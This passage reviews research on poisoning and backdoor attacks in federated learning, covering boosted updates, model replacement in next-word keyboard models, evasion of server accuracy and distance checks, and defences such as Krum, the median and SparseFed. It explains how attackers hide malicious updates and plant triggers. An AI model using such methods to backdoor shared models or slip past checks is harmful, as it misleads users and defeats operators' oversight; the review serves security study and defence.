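Some defences the researchers tried had little effect. Limiting the size of updates, at a level that did not harm the main task, disrupted the backdoor during training but barely changed its final success. Random noise strong enough to interfere noticeably with the main task still left the backdoor's success rate at about 75 per cent.

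Taking the median instead of the average did stop the attack. In the toy example, the server would receive nine changes of 0 and one of −8 for the rare word, so the median would be 0. But Yoo and Kwak found that the backdoor returned noticeably when the attacker controlled 20 per cent of clients, a share they consider unrealistic. Their implementation also made training take four to five times as long, even though they used the median only for the embedding table. To compute a median, the server also needs to see each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

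The attack assumes that the malicious client controls its training software completely. Yoo and Kwak call this a strong assumption and add that the attacker's share may be far smaller in a real system with more than 10,000 clients.

### How much evidence there is for spam filters

A brief literature search found no experiment in which a malicious client poisons a federated spam filter. The case that such an attack could work therefore rests on the rare-word mechanism, experiments with other kinds of text, and attacks against filters trained by a single organisation.

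Li and colleagues come closest to testing poisoning under federated training, but they tested the two separately. Their federated runs had no attacker, and their poisoning tests used the centrally trained filter. The attacker in those tests posts false spam reports on social networks, hoping that someone will collect them as training data.

These tests also reversed the aim of the attack described above. The attacker wanted the filter to mark legitimate messages that mention a certain brand, such as notices from a bank, as spam, much like the rival's bid in the focused attack on SpamBayes. Li and colleagues inserted a brand name into ordinary tweets, labelled them "spam" and added them to the training data. When these tweets made up 1 per cent of the spam examples, the filter misclassified up to 54 per cent of new legitimate messages containing the name. Above 15 per cent, it misclassified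 nearly all of them.

Overall accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points at the 1 per cent level. It fell by 1.4 points when the researchers added the same share of mislabelled messages without a brand name, and by about 1.6 points when they put the name into genuine spam and kept the correct label. Correctly labelled spam should do little damage to a filter, so part of the drop may come from retraining rather than the attack.

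Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who corrupts the legitimate examples. They considered this unlikely because those messages come from end users, and controlling many users would take a lot of resources. That reasoning does not apply to a federated filter, where a malicious client labels its own examples. The client would still have to overcome averaging with other clients' updates, and Li and colleagues' experiments do not show how many devices that would take.

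Recent work on phishing leaves the same gap. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review, describes three 2024 studies that applied federated learning to text messages and compares them by accuracy. One matched or beat centralized training on Vietnamese spam, one had low accuracy, and one came close to or exceeded its starting accuracy after nine rounds. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) proposes another federated detector.

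Dogan and colleagues' federated phishing detector reached 87.8 per cent accuracy with five simulated clients, compared with 86.0 per cent for the centrally trained model. They leave poisoning to future work. They hypothesise that secure aggregation would help reduce the risk, although it also hides malicious updates. Their detector missed 17 per cent of phishing pages with no attacker present, so an operator could easily mistake a few misses caused by poisoning for ordinary errors.

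### Attack traffic that a household filter learns as normal

The evidence for intrusion detection is more direct. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues attacked, each client is a security gateway, a home router that monitors the traffic of every device in the house. The gateways jointly train a neural network for each type of device to recognise its normal traffic. When a device's traffic does not match this pattern, the gateway raises an alarm.

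The attacker wants the model to accept traffic from malware such as Mirai, which takes over household devices, and otherwise to work as before. It controls a device in the home, but no gateway, and mixes some malicious traffic into the device's normal traffic. The gateway records both as normal and trains on them, so the poisoned update comes from a client that follows the rules.

The gateway's existing model limits how much malicious traffic the attacker can add, because too much sets off the alarm. In tests on five types of device, the alarm went off on average when malicious traffic reached about 37 per cent of the normal volume. Below the limit, as with the rare word, no gateway has training examples that counteract the attacker's, because the gateways train only on traffic they take to be normal.

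In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation of 100 gateways with traffic from a weather station, the model accepted all the malicious traffic when 20 per cent of gateways had a compromised device and the malicious traffic was 35 per cent of the normal volume. It did not accept all of it when 5 per cent of gateways or fewer were attacked. Yoo and Kwak's attack needed far fewer clients, possibly because their attacker could change a few little-used weights directly, whereas Nguyen and colleagues relied on ordinary training to alter weights that all traffic shares.

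Main-task accuracy was 100 per cent in all of these attacks, but Nguyen and colleagues define it as the share of normal traffic that the model accepts as normal, so it does not count missed attacks. They define attack success as the share of malicious traffic that the model accepts. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore score 100 per cent on both measures. To show that the attack was targeted, they would also need to measure the share of other malicious traffic that the poisoned model still detects, which is not among their four measures.

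They also tried grouping the gateways' models into two clusters and discarding the smaller one. With a quarter of gateways affected, this removed the poisoned models when malicious traffic was 30 per cent of the normal volume. It failed at 20 per cent, and the model accepted all malicious traffic after three rounds. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise did not stop the attack, and the strongest noise reduced the share of normal traffic accepted to 94.2 per cent.

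### A success rate that follows accuracy

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, tested a model that sorts network traffic into benign and malicious. After an attacker altered 1 per cent of one client's data, accuracy and attack success were both about 0.96. The paper does not seem to use "attack success" in its usual sense. If it did, these figures would be strong evidence for a hidden targeted attack.

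Nowroozi and colleagues used two clients, one of them poisoned, and two large traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW. They measured the success of a label-flipping attack by flipping every label in the test data and recomputing accuracy. With only two classes, this swaps right and wrong answers, so the result is 1 minus the ordinary accuracy and measures how bad the model is in general.

For the attack that gave 0.96, the researchers altered the data column that most influenced the model. To measure success, they gave each benign test example that column's average value for malicious traffic, and each malicious example the average for benign traffic. The reported success closely followed accuracy, even when the model misclassified almost every example.

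| Attack and data | Share poisoned | Accuracy | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, CIC | 1% | 0.043 | 0.956 |
| Flipped labels, CIC | 3% | 0.968 | 0.033 |
| Altered column, CIC | 1% | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Altered column, CIC | 3% | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Altered column, UNSW | 4% | 0.095 | 0.109 |

"Success" here most likely means accuracy on the altered test data again. If so, 0.96 means that the model classified 96 per cent of the altered examples correctly, so the alteration hardly affected it. But 0.96 could instead be the share of wrong answers, in which case the model relied on this one column so heavily that swapping its values reversed nearly every answer. A cleanly trained model might have the same weakness to altered inputs.

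The swings in accuracy are a further reason for caution. Flipping 1 per cent of labels at one client apparently produced a model that was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet flipping 3 per cent did no harm. A possible explanation is that the clients' losses were high even without an attack. They were 0.64 and 0.68 on the two collections, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives each class a probability of one half, so small differences between training runs could switch many answers from one class to the other.

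Nowroozi and colleagues count an attack as successful if accuracy and attack success are both at least 0.40, which random guessing would achieve in a two-class task. They also give no success rate for a model trained on clean data, so their attack success rate of 0.96 does not show that poisoning had any effect.

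## One chosen image: a sandal classified as a sneaker

An attacker may want the model to make only one mistake. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies ten clients that jointly train a model to recognise items of clothing. An attacker controls one of the clients and wants the model to label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attacker does not alter the picture, so the attack has no trigger. As in any targeted attack, the attacker also wants the model to do well on all other pictures.

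The images come from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The model is a small neural network that reaches 91.7 per cent accuracy when trained on the whole training set in one place. In the federated version, all ten clients take part in every round, and training ends when the model reaches 91 per cent accuracy or after 40 rounds.

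Bhagoji and colleagues chose some conditions that make the attack harder. The attacker controls one client and cannot see what the others send in the current round. The clients hold similar mixtures of pictures, so honest updates resemble one another and an odd one is easier to notice. The similar mixtures also mean that honest clients keep training the model on correctly labeled sandals.

### Why the attacker has to boost its update

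The attacker has a list of $r$ chosen inputs $x_i$, each with a target label $\tau_i$, and wants the global model to give as many of these labels as possible:

$$\max_{w_G} \; \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i; w_G) = \tau_i\big]$$

Here $f(x; w_G)$ is the label that the global model with weights $w_G$ gives to the input $x$, and the bracket is 1 if that label is the target and 0 otherwise. For the sandal, $r$ is 1, so the sum is either 0 or 1.

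Training cannot maximise this count directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. The attacker therefore minimises the loss on the chosen inputs with their target labels. This loss falls gradually as the model gets closer to predicting "sneaker".

A further difficulty is that averaging dilutes the attacker's update. Suppose that the attacker trains its own copy of the model until the copy labels the sandal as a sneaker, and that this takes a change $d$ to the weights. If it sends $d$, only a tenth of the change reaches the global model. If it sends $10d$ instead, the factor of ten cancels. With $w$ for the old global weights and $\delta_i$ for the nine honest updates, the result is:

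$$w_{\text{new}} = w + d + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{honest } i}\delta_i$$

This technique is called boosting. The sum still includes the honest updates, which may undo part of $d$, but the attacker can send a new correction in every round.

The plain attack uses only boosting and the loss on the sandal. The global model gave the wrong label, "sneaker", a probability of 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, and it still became accurate on the validation set. When the attacker also accounted for the other clients' likely updates, by assuming they would resemble those of the previous round, the probability reached 0.82 in round 2.

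Bhagoji and colleagues also tried leaving the scaling to the training program, which in principle can find a large enough update. This met the attacker's goal in only 4 of 10 rounds. It also took about four times as long as an honest client's training, and a server might drop a client that is always late.

Mislabelled data did not change the global model's answer when the malicious client trained normally, without boosting its update. Bhagoji and colleagues added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled "sneaker", to the client's training set, and also tried copies with slight random noise. Earlier research on a single, centrally trained network had needed only about 50 poisoned examples. Boosting the update from the mislabelled data harmed the global model, because it also magnified everything the client had learned from its ordinary pictures. In their own attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues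 boost only the part of the update that serves the malicious goal, whereas in model replacement the attacker boosts the entire update.

This result fits the conjecture in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that data poisoning is the weaker form of attack. But the experiment covered only one malicious client in ten and one image, and Nguyen and colleagues' attack on household gateways succeeded with poisoned data alone.

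### Two checks on each client

Plain federated averaging does not test individual updates. To make the attack harder, Bhagoji and colleagues defined two checks that a server could run. Both require the server to see each client's update, so neither works under secure aggregation.

One check measures accuracy. The server adds a client's update $\delta_i$ to the old global model and tests the result on its validation set. It then tests the model that it would get by combining everyone else's updates, $w_{\text{others}}$. The client passes if its own model is not much worse:

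$$\text{accuracy}(w_{\text{others}}) - \text{accuracy}(w + \delta_i) < \gamma$$

(Both the 2018 and the 2019 versions of the study print the subtraction the other way round, which would let through any model, however bad. The condition here follows their description in words.)

Honest clients' models also vary in accuracy, so the server will reject some of them if the threshold $\gamma$ is too small. If $\gamma$ is too large, the check detects few malicious updates. Bhagoji and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points.

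Boosting makes this check more sensitive. Averaging shrinks the boosted update to a tenth of its size in the global model. For the check, the server adds the full update, which moves the tested model ten times as far.

The other check compares updates with one another. For each client, the server finds the smallest distance $a$ and the largest distance $b$ from its update to any other. It also finds the smallest distance $A$ and the largest distance $B$ among the remaining clients' updates. The client passes if $|b - A|$ and $|a - B|$ are both below a threshold $\kappa$.

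Suppose the other clients' updates are between 2 and 3 apart, and $\kappa$ is 1.5. A client whose distances run from 2.2 to 2.9 passes, since the two differences are 0.9 and 0.8. A client at distances of 5 to 6 fails, with differences of 4 and 2. A client at distances of 0.5 to 0.9 also fails, because $|0.5 - 3|$ is 2.5. The check therefore catches updates that are too close to all the others as well as those that are too far away.

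The plain attack failed both checks. The malicious client's own model never came within 10 percentage points of the global model's accuracy, which is unsurprising after training on one mislabelled picture. The distances between its updates and the honest ones also shrank from round to round, while the distances among honest updates stayed about the same. This is probably because once the global model assigns the wrong label with high confidence, the attacker has little left to change and sends an update close to zero.

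The server in this experiment evidently did not act on the checks. If it had, it would have thrown out every malicious update and the attack would have failed.

### Adding the server's checks to the attacker's goal

Bhagoji and colleagues next gave the attacker an objective with three parts. The first is the loss on the sandal, still boosted, which trains the model to give the wrong answer. The second is the ordinary training loss on the client's own pictures, which keeps its model accurate so that it can pass the accuracy check. The third penalises distance from the average honest update of the previous round, which the attacker uses because it cannot see the current updates. This penalty is meant to get the update past the distance check, which ordinary training alone does not guarantee because two equally accurate models can have quite different weights.

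With this objective, the malicious client again made the global model mislabel the sandal, and it passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Its updates were about as far from those of honest clients as honest clients' updates were from each other. A server that enforced the accuracy check could still have detected the client in the five rounds it failed.

The three parts conflict when the client minimises their sum. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore tried optimising the malicious goal and the concealment goals in turn, which they call alternating minimisation. The malicious client's accuracy then stayed close to the global model's, and the client passed the checks in almost all rounds. Its distances from honest clients always overlapped with the distances among those clients.

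Concealment slowed the attack down. The study gives these values for the global model's confidence that the sandal is a sneaker:

| Round | Plain attack | Alternating attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

(The study's text reports high confidence from round 2 for the alternating attack, which does not match the 0.17.) A delay of a round or two matters little when training lasts longer than that.

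These results depend on the thresholds. Ten percentage points is a generous allowance for a model that ends at about 91 per cent. A stricter limit might have caught more of the malicious updates, but it might also have rejected honest clients. Bhagoji and colleagues do not report how many honest clients would fail at any threshold, so the experiment does not show how strict a server could be without rejecting too many of them.

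### Krum

The server can also change the aggregation rule so that a strange update has less influence. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that some such change is necessary. If the server uses any fixed weighted average, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can send one that makes the average equal any value it chooses.

Their alternative, Krum, selects one client's update and discards the rest. There are $n$ clients, and $f$ is the server's assumed upper bound on the number of malicious ones. Krum works as follows.

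1. Measure the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. With ten clients and one attacker, this means seven neighbours.
3. Apply the update with the lowest total to the global model.

Counting only the nearest neighbours stops malicious clients from using extreme values to drag the centre of the group towards an accomplice. To tolerate $f$ attackers, Krum needs the total number of clients, $n$, to be greater than $2f + 2$, so one attacker requires at least five clients.

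Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum selects points, on average, in roughly the right direction for reducing the overall loss. This holds even if the update came from an attacker, which they do not rule out. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the same vector, the true gradient, and that their errors are small. For ten clients and one attacker, their formula requires the typical error to be below about a fifth of the true gradient's length. This limit is harder to meet late in training, when the gradient is short.

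When Bhagoji and colleagues ran the alternating attack against Krum, the rule selected the malicious client in 26 of 40 rounds. A random choice among ten clients would have picked it about four times. The global model became accurate but classified the sandal as a sneaker. Krum also reduced the need for boosting, because it applies the chosen update whole instead of dividing it by ten.

A toy calculation suggests how this can happen. If a model has a million weights and honest updates vary around their average by about 0.001 in each, then each honest update lies about 1 away from the average and about 1.4 away from any other honest update. An malicious update equal to the average plus a shift of 0.5 in one direction lies only about 1.1 from each honest update, so Krum selects it over all of them. Yet 0.5 is 500 times the normal variation in that direction, and a distance summed over a million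 weights is a poor measure of how such a shift affects one picture.

Krum selected the plain attack's malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, which was too often for the attacker's purposes. The global model's accuracy was extremely low because most rounds trained it only to misclassify the sandal. Krum may have selected the malicious updates partly because they were close to zero, as described above. If honest updates scatter widely, an update near zero can be closer to each of them than they are to one another.

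### The coordinate-wise median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse another rule, which updates each weight by the median of the clients' proposed changes. They prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks as the clients have more data and as the malicious share $\alpha$ falls. In their bound, the attackers contribute a term proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of examples per client. The attackers' influence is limited but not zero, and the paper shows that for a well-behaved class of losses no algorithm can do substantially better.

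The median makes boosting pointless. If nine honest clients propose changes of −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousandths to some weight, the median is 0. An attacker that adds a tenth value of +5 moves the median to 0.5, halfway between the two middle values, and sending +5,000 instead gives the same result. The attacker can only shift each weight slightly, but it can shift many weights at once, each in the direction that suits it.

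Bhagoji and colleagues ran the plain attack, without boosting, against this rule. In 11 of 14 rounds, the global model was about 90 per cent confident that the sandal was a sneaker. Its general accuracy remained good.

The median worked better against Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack, probably because honest clients who never see the word all propose a change of 0 to its weights. Honest clients propose many different changes to an image classifier's weights, which leaves a gap the attacker can use.

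The alternating attack failed against the median, as an appendix to the study reports:

| Aggregation rule | Attack | Effect on the sandal | Global model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Plain | Confidently mislabelled | Good |
| Average | Alternating | Confidently mislabelled | Good |
| Krum | Plain | Attacker selected in 34 of 40 rounds | Extremely low |
| Krum | Alternating | Mislabelled; attacker selected in 26 of 40 rounds | Good |
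| Median | Plain, no boosting | Confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds | Good |
| Median | Alternating | Attack not effective | Not stated |

Bhagoji and colleagues do not explain this failure. Perhaps an update that closely imitates honest ones no longer pushes enough weights past the middle values. The study does not show an attack that both overcomes the median and passes the accuracy check, so a server that used both defenses might have been better protected than either result suggests.

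### Why a guarantee of convergence is not enough

Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. set out to stop attackers who want to keep the model from learning. Their proofs therefore concern convergence, meaning that training settles on a model with a low average loss. The attacker in Bhagoji et al. also wants training to converge.

In a model with only two weights, suppose the first affects every picture and the second affects almost nothing except the sandal. The direction that best reduces the average loss is (1, 0). An update of (1, 1) moves just as far in that direction, so it satisfies a requirement to point broadly the right way. After ten such rounds, the first weight is where honest training would have put it, and the second has moved by 10. The average loss is almost the same as it would be after honest training, but the model may classify the sandal differently.

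Real networks do not separate so neatly, but they have enough weights to fit one odd example with little effect on the others. The proofs also assume conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out. Even where the conditions hold, a model can have a low average loss and still get one example wrong.

### Looking for the attack in the model's explanations

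Bhagoji and colleagues compared a clean model that labelled the sandal correctly with a poisoned model that labelled it as a sneaker. They used several techniques that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. The resulting images looked almost the same for both models, so they would be little help in recognising the poisoned one.

They compared the images by eye and showed only a few examples, so a numerical comparison could still find differences. *FedLAD* (2025), a paper on another defence, describes a later method, Sherpa, that uses differences in such explanations to separate malicious clients from honest ones. Sherpa compares the clients' individual models, which should show the attacker's changes more strongly than the global model does.

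### Larger tests and later defences

The main experiment has one target, ten clients and a small network. Some of the additional tests went beyond this setup, and the attack was less effective in them.

- With ten chosen pictures instead of one, the plain attack reduced the global model's accuracy. The alternating attack avoided this.
- With 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round, the wrong answer came and went, because many rounds included only honest clients. The plain attack still met its goal at the end of training. The alternating attack also installed the wrong answer, but the malicious client had too little data of its own to make its model very accurate.
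- On census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the plain attack lowered accuracy from 84.8 to about 80 per cent. With the alternating attack, accuracy was 84 per cent and confidence in the wrong answer only about 0.7.

None of these tests resembles a service with millions of phones, where one client would rarely take part and would need an enormous boost. The study includes no results on whether other sandals were classified as sneakers. The model's overall accuracy makes a widespread change unlikely, but a few images similar to the chosen one could also have been misclassified.

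In the 2019 published version, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that better comparisons of how updates are distributed might help to detect such attacks. Three of them later worked on *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), a defence that limits influence instead. *SparseFed* caps the size of each device's contribution, which directly counters boosting. The server then combines the contributions and applies only the largest entries of the result, so most weights do not change in a given round.

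Small image collections are still common in this research. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent tested only on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Fashion-MNIST was meant to replace. They consider MNIST naturally resistant to poisoning, so even a weak defence can look good on it. About 40 per cent of the papers used overly simple attacks. Most studies also test against only data poisoning or only model poisoning, a problem that *SoK* (2025) addresses with a benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences.

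Krum has done much better elsewhere. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that Krum cut the success rate of a targeted backdoor about fifteenfold in a small federation. The malicious update was distinctive enough for Krum to reject it consistently. In Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating attack, the client trained its update to lie close to the honest ones, which removed the difference Krum relies on.

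## A phone keyboard that recommends a brand

The attacker in the sandal experiment wanted the model to misclassify one picture that the attacker already had. A company that wants phone keyboards to recommend its product faces a different problem, because strangers will write the sentences it wants to influence. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) studied this kind of goal. In one example, the attacker wants the model to suggest "delicious" after a user types "pasta from Astoria is", and to predict the next word as usual for other text. In a parallel experiment with images, the attacker wants the model to classify cars of a certain colour as birds.

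Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, name Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri as deployed uses of federated learning. They imagine a company that alters the software on its employees' work phones so that the shared model completes a rival's name with the claim that the rival steals from customers.

### Triggers that users supply

If a backdoor's trigger is an added mark, someone has to add it to the input. An attacker targeting a phone keyboard cannot do this, because they have no access to what other people type. They therefore need a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is something users type anyway, in this case the start of a sentence. A user who types those words activates the backdoor without knowing it.

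Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a single suggested word may change some users' opinion of an event, a person or a brand. Their experiments measure whether the model suggests the word but don't measure its effect on users' opinions.

They also call backdoors with added marks "strictly weaker" than evasion, because both require an altered picture but the backdoor also requires tampering with the training. This may go too far, since an evasion attack often has to compute a new alteration for each picture, while a model that has learned a mark responds to it on any picture.

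Users who accept the suggested word could help preserve the backdoor, because their phones may later train on that word as the correct answer. The experiments use a fixed collection of old posts, so they do not include this effect.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server combines updates by a slightly different formula from the one in the first section. With $K$ for the number of clients in the whole federation and $m$ for the number that take part in a round, the new global model is

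$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

The operator sets the global learning rate $\eta$ to control how far the model moves in each round. If $\eta = K/m$, the server adds the plain average of the $m$ updates. If $\eta$ is smaller, the server adds only a fraction of that average.

The attacker first trains a model $X$ on its own device, using ordinary examples together with examples of the backdoor. $X$ is good at the main task and also gives the attacker's answer on the trigger. The attacker wants the next global model to be $X$, so it sets $w_{t+1} = X$ and solves for its own update:

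$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X - w_t) \;-\; \sum_{\text{honest } i}\Delta_i$$

It does not know the honest updates. Near the end of training, however, the global model has already learned what the clients have in common. Each honest update then mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these differ in direction, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker can leave it out:

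$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} \approx \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It is boosting applied to the whole difference between the attacker's model and the current one. Substituting this update into the server's formula shows what the approximation costs:

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{\text{honest } i}\Delta_i$$

The new global model is $X$ plus the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway. The backdoor remains in the model when that step is small.

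Suppose that $K/\eta$ is 100, that 99 honest clients take part, and that the attacker needs one weight to rise by 0.3, so it sends +30. If the honest changes to this weight are random, with a typical size of 0.1, they add up to about 1 and move the weight by about 0.01. But early in training, all 99 honest clients might send −0.1, which would lower the weight by 0.099 and undo about a third of the attacker's change in the same round.

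### The factor of 100

The scaling factor $K/\eta$ is about 100 in both experiments, but for different reasons.

The image experiment has 100 clients and a global learning rate of 1, so the attacker has to multiply its update by 100. Only ten clients take part in each round, so the server adds a tenth of their average to the shared model. One factor of ten offsets the averaging, and the other offsets the server's small step.

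The keyboard experiment has more than 80,000 clients and a learning rate of about 800, so the boost factor, clients divided by learning rate, is again roughly 100. Each round includes 100 clients and the server adds nearly their full average, so almost all of the boost offsets the averaging. A larger federation therefore does not by itself require a larger boost. Under plain federated averaging with equal amounts of data, the necessary factor is the number of clients in the round, which was ten for Bhagoji and colleagues.

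An attacker may not know $K$ or $\eta$, but the attack does not depend on an exact factor. In the keyboard experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack success rate was still high with factors below 100, and that factors above 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy.

### What one malicious round achieved

For the image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 unevenly among the 100 simulated clients and used a network with 2.7 million weights. For the keyboard experiment, they used posts from November 2017 on the discussion site Reddit and treated each user as a client. They kept the 83,293 users with 150 to 500 posts, who averaged 247 each. This network had 10 million weights and chose the next word from the 50,000 most frequent ones.

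The attacker waited until the models had nearly converged, when the image model classified 92 per cent of test pictures correctly and the keyboard model predicted 19 per cent of next words. A score of 19 per cent is normal for next-word prediction, since most sentences can continue in many ways.

A single malicious update then raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent, averaged over six car colours in the image experiment and ten sentences in the keyboard experiment. Poisoned data without scaling did not install the backdoor in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no harm to main-task accuracy. When they put all ten sentences into one update, the model completed each as the attacker intended at least 90 per cent of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent.

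They also measured the average success over 100 rounds for attackers who control a fixed share of the clients and attack whenever the server selects one of them. In the image experiment, an attacker with 1 per cent of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20 per cent. One per cent was a single client, which the server would select in about ten of the 100 rounds.

In the keyboard experiment, an attacker who controlled 0.01 per cent of the clients, or about eight users, achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent. The server selects 100 of 83,293 users per round, so an attacker-controlled user would be selected about once in 100 rounds. The 50 per cent is therefore probably an average over the rounds before the attacker was first selected, when the model never suggested the chosen word, and later rounds, when it usually did.

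The number of clients that data poisoning would need for the same result is less certain. The 2018 version of the paper gives 4,000, or 5 per cent of the clients. A 2019 revision gives 400 in its introduction and 2.5 per cent in its results, which would be about 2,000. In the abstract of the published version, Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that model replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning, without giving a number. These figures are 50 to 500 times the eight clients that model replacement needed.

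A backdoor with an added mark was harder to install. The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary pictures in its training data, because otherwise its model tended to classify most pictures as birds. Data poisoning failed completely in this test. Its success rate was 10 per cent, the same as a model with no backdoor would score, because birds are a tenth of the collection.

### Why backdoors fade or last

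Once the attacker stops taking part, only honest clients train the model. In the 2018 experiments, the backdoors lasted for almost 100 epochs (apparently meaning rounds). The car backdoors faded fairly quickly because honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of cars in the chosen colour. The sentence backdoors lasted longer because few users write such sentences.

The rare word in the toy spam filter lasted for the same reason. A sentence backdoor is less durable because a network uses the same weights for many sentences, so training on other text can still disturb the backdoor by accident.

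Rare contexts also make a backdoor easier to install. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested five backdoors that differed only in the last word of the trigger "pasta from Astoria is" or in the word suggested after it. For each one, they measured how large the malicious update had to be for a high success rate.

| Last word of the trigger | Suggested word | Occurrences of the last word | Occurrences of the suggested word | Size of update |
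|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | amazing | 8,600,000 | 1,100,000 | 37.3 |
| is | delicious | 8,600,000 | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| is | palatable | 8,600,000 | 1,000 | 89.5 |
| looks | delicious | 250,000 | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | delicious | 11,000 | 11,000 | 26.7 |

The update was smaller when the trigger ended in a rare word and the suggested word was common. A model already gives common words a fair probability in many contexts, so a smaller change is enough to make it suggest one. A brand name is usually a rare word, so a company would find it easier to install praise for its brand than the name. These results are only a rough guide, because they come from five pairs built on one sentence.

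How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is inserted. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the pasta backdoor in the very early rounds, the model soon forgot it. Backdoors inserted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, the clients' updates all teach the model the same frequent words, so they add up to large changes that overwrite the attacker's. Later, the updates mostly cancel out, which makes model replacement possible and also protects the backdoor afterwards.

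An early attack can still do harm, because some users may adopt a model before it converges if it is accurate enough for them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that an operator who keeps training a deployed model gives the attacker more chances to take part and renew the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how long a backdoor survives without renewal. They define its lifespan by counting rounds $t$ from the attacker's departure:

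$$l = \max\{\,t : \text{attack success rate of } w_t > \kappa\,\}$$

The threshold $\kappa$ is normally 50 per cent. (In words, they describe the lifespan as the first round below the threshold, whereas the formula gives the last round above it. The two differ noticeably if success dips and then recovers.)

In the main test, 8,000 simulated clients trained a next-word model on Reddit posts, with ten clients per round. To prevent model replacement, the server limited the size of each update, so the attacker could not rely on one heavily boosted update. The existing attack needed at least 40 malicious rounds to reach full success on all the triggers. After the attacker left, the attack's success rate fell below 50 per cent in 11 rounds and to zero in 24.

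If the rate had fallen by the same proportion in every round, it would still have been about 22 per cent after 24 rounds. It fell faster than that, probably because the model suggests the word with the highest score. Honest training can lower the score of the attacker's word for some time without changing the suggestion, until another word scores higher.

Eleven rounds is much shorter than the lifespans in the 2018 experiments. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose triggers made of fairly common words, such as sentences that begin with "people in" and the name of a country, so honest clients often train on similar text.

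Zhang and colleagues' own method, Neurotoxin, makes the backdoor last longer by confining it to weights that honest clients seldom change much. Such weights exist because most of the change in honest training usually occurs in a small number of weights. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor's success rate was above 50 per cent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. They tested ten combinations of task and model, some with text and some with images, and concluded that the method can make a backdoor last twice as long as the best earlier ones.

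The Neurotoxin paper also reports that its attack can install a backdoor triggered by a single word. According to the paper, earlier attacks could not, because honest updates almost always overwrite the embedding of a single word. This presumably applies to words in ordinary use. Yoo and Kwak's triggers were also very short, but were strings of letters that honest clients hardly ever encounter.

These results offer operators a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues observe that a short period of further training was enough to erase earlier backdoors, and they mention training the model on trusted devices before release as an option. This remedy is weaker against long-lasting backdoors, and for a trigger like the pasta sentence, the trusted devices would have to hold text that happens to correct it.

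### The exchange with Bhagoji and colleagues

Bhagoji and colleagues describe their project and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' as concurrent and independent, and distinguish them by how much of its update the client boosts. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticise Bhagoji and colleagues' attack over convergence and forgetting.

Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when they train on something new, which is called forgetting. A client that trains only on a wrong answer for the sandal may make its model worse at classifying other pictures, and boosting would magnify the damage. In model replacement, the attacker trains on ordinary and malicious examples together, so $X$ already performs well on the main task before boosting.

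Bhagoji and colleagues' results partly address this criticism, since their global model converged even under the plain attack, and the alternating attack also trains on ordinary pictures. But their networks were small, and the plain attack lowered accuracy with ten chosen pictures instead of one, so a problem could still arise in larger networks or with more ambitious goals.

In their test with mislabelled data, boosting the whole update harmed the global model, which seems to count against model replacement too. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues boosted the whole update by a factor of 100 with almost no loss of accuracy.

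Timing may explain the contrast. The malicious client in Bhagoji and colleagues' work attacks from the early rounds, when the model is still learning so much that even honest updates are large. Multiplying an update of that size by ten can move the model far past a good solution. Model replacement happens near convergence, when ordinary training changes the model little, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues also train $X$ to stay close to the current global model.

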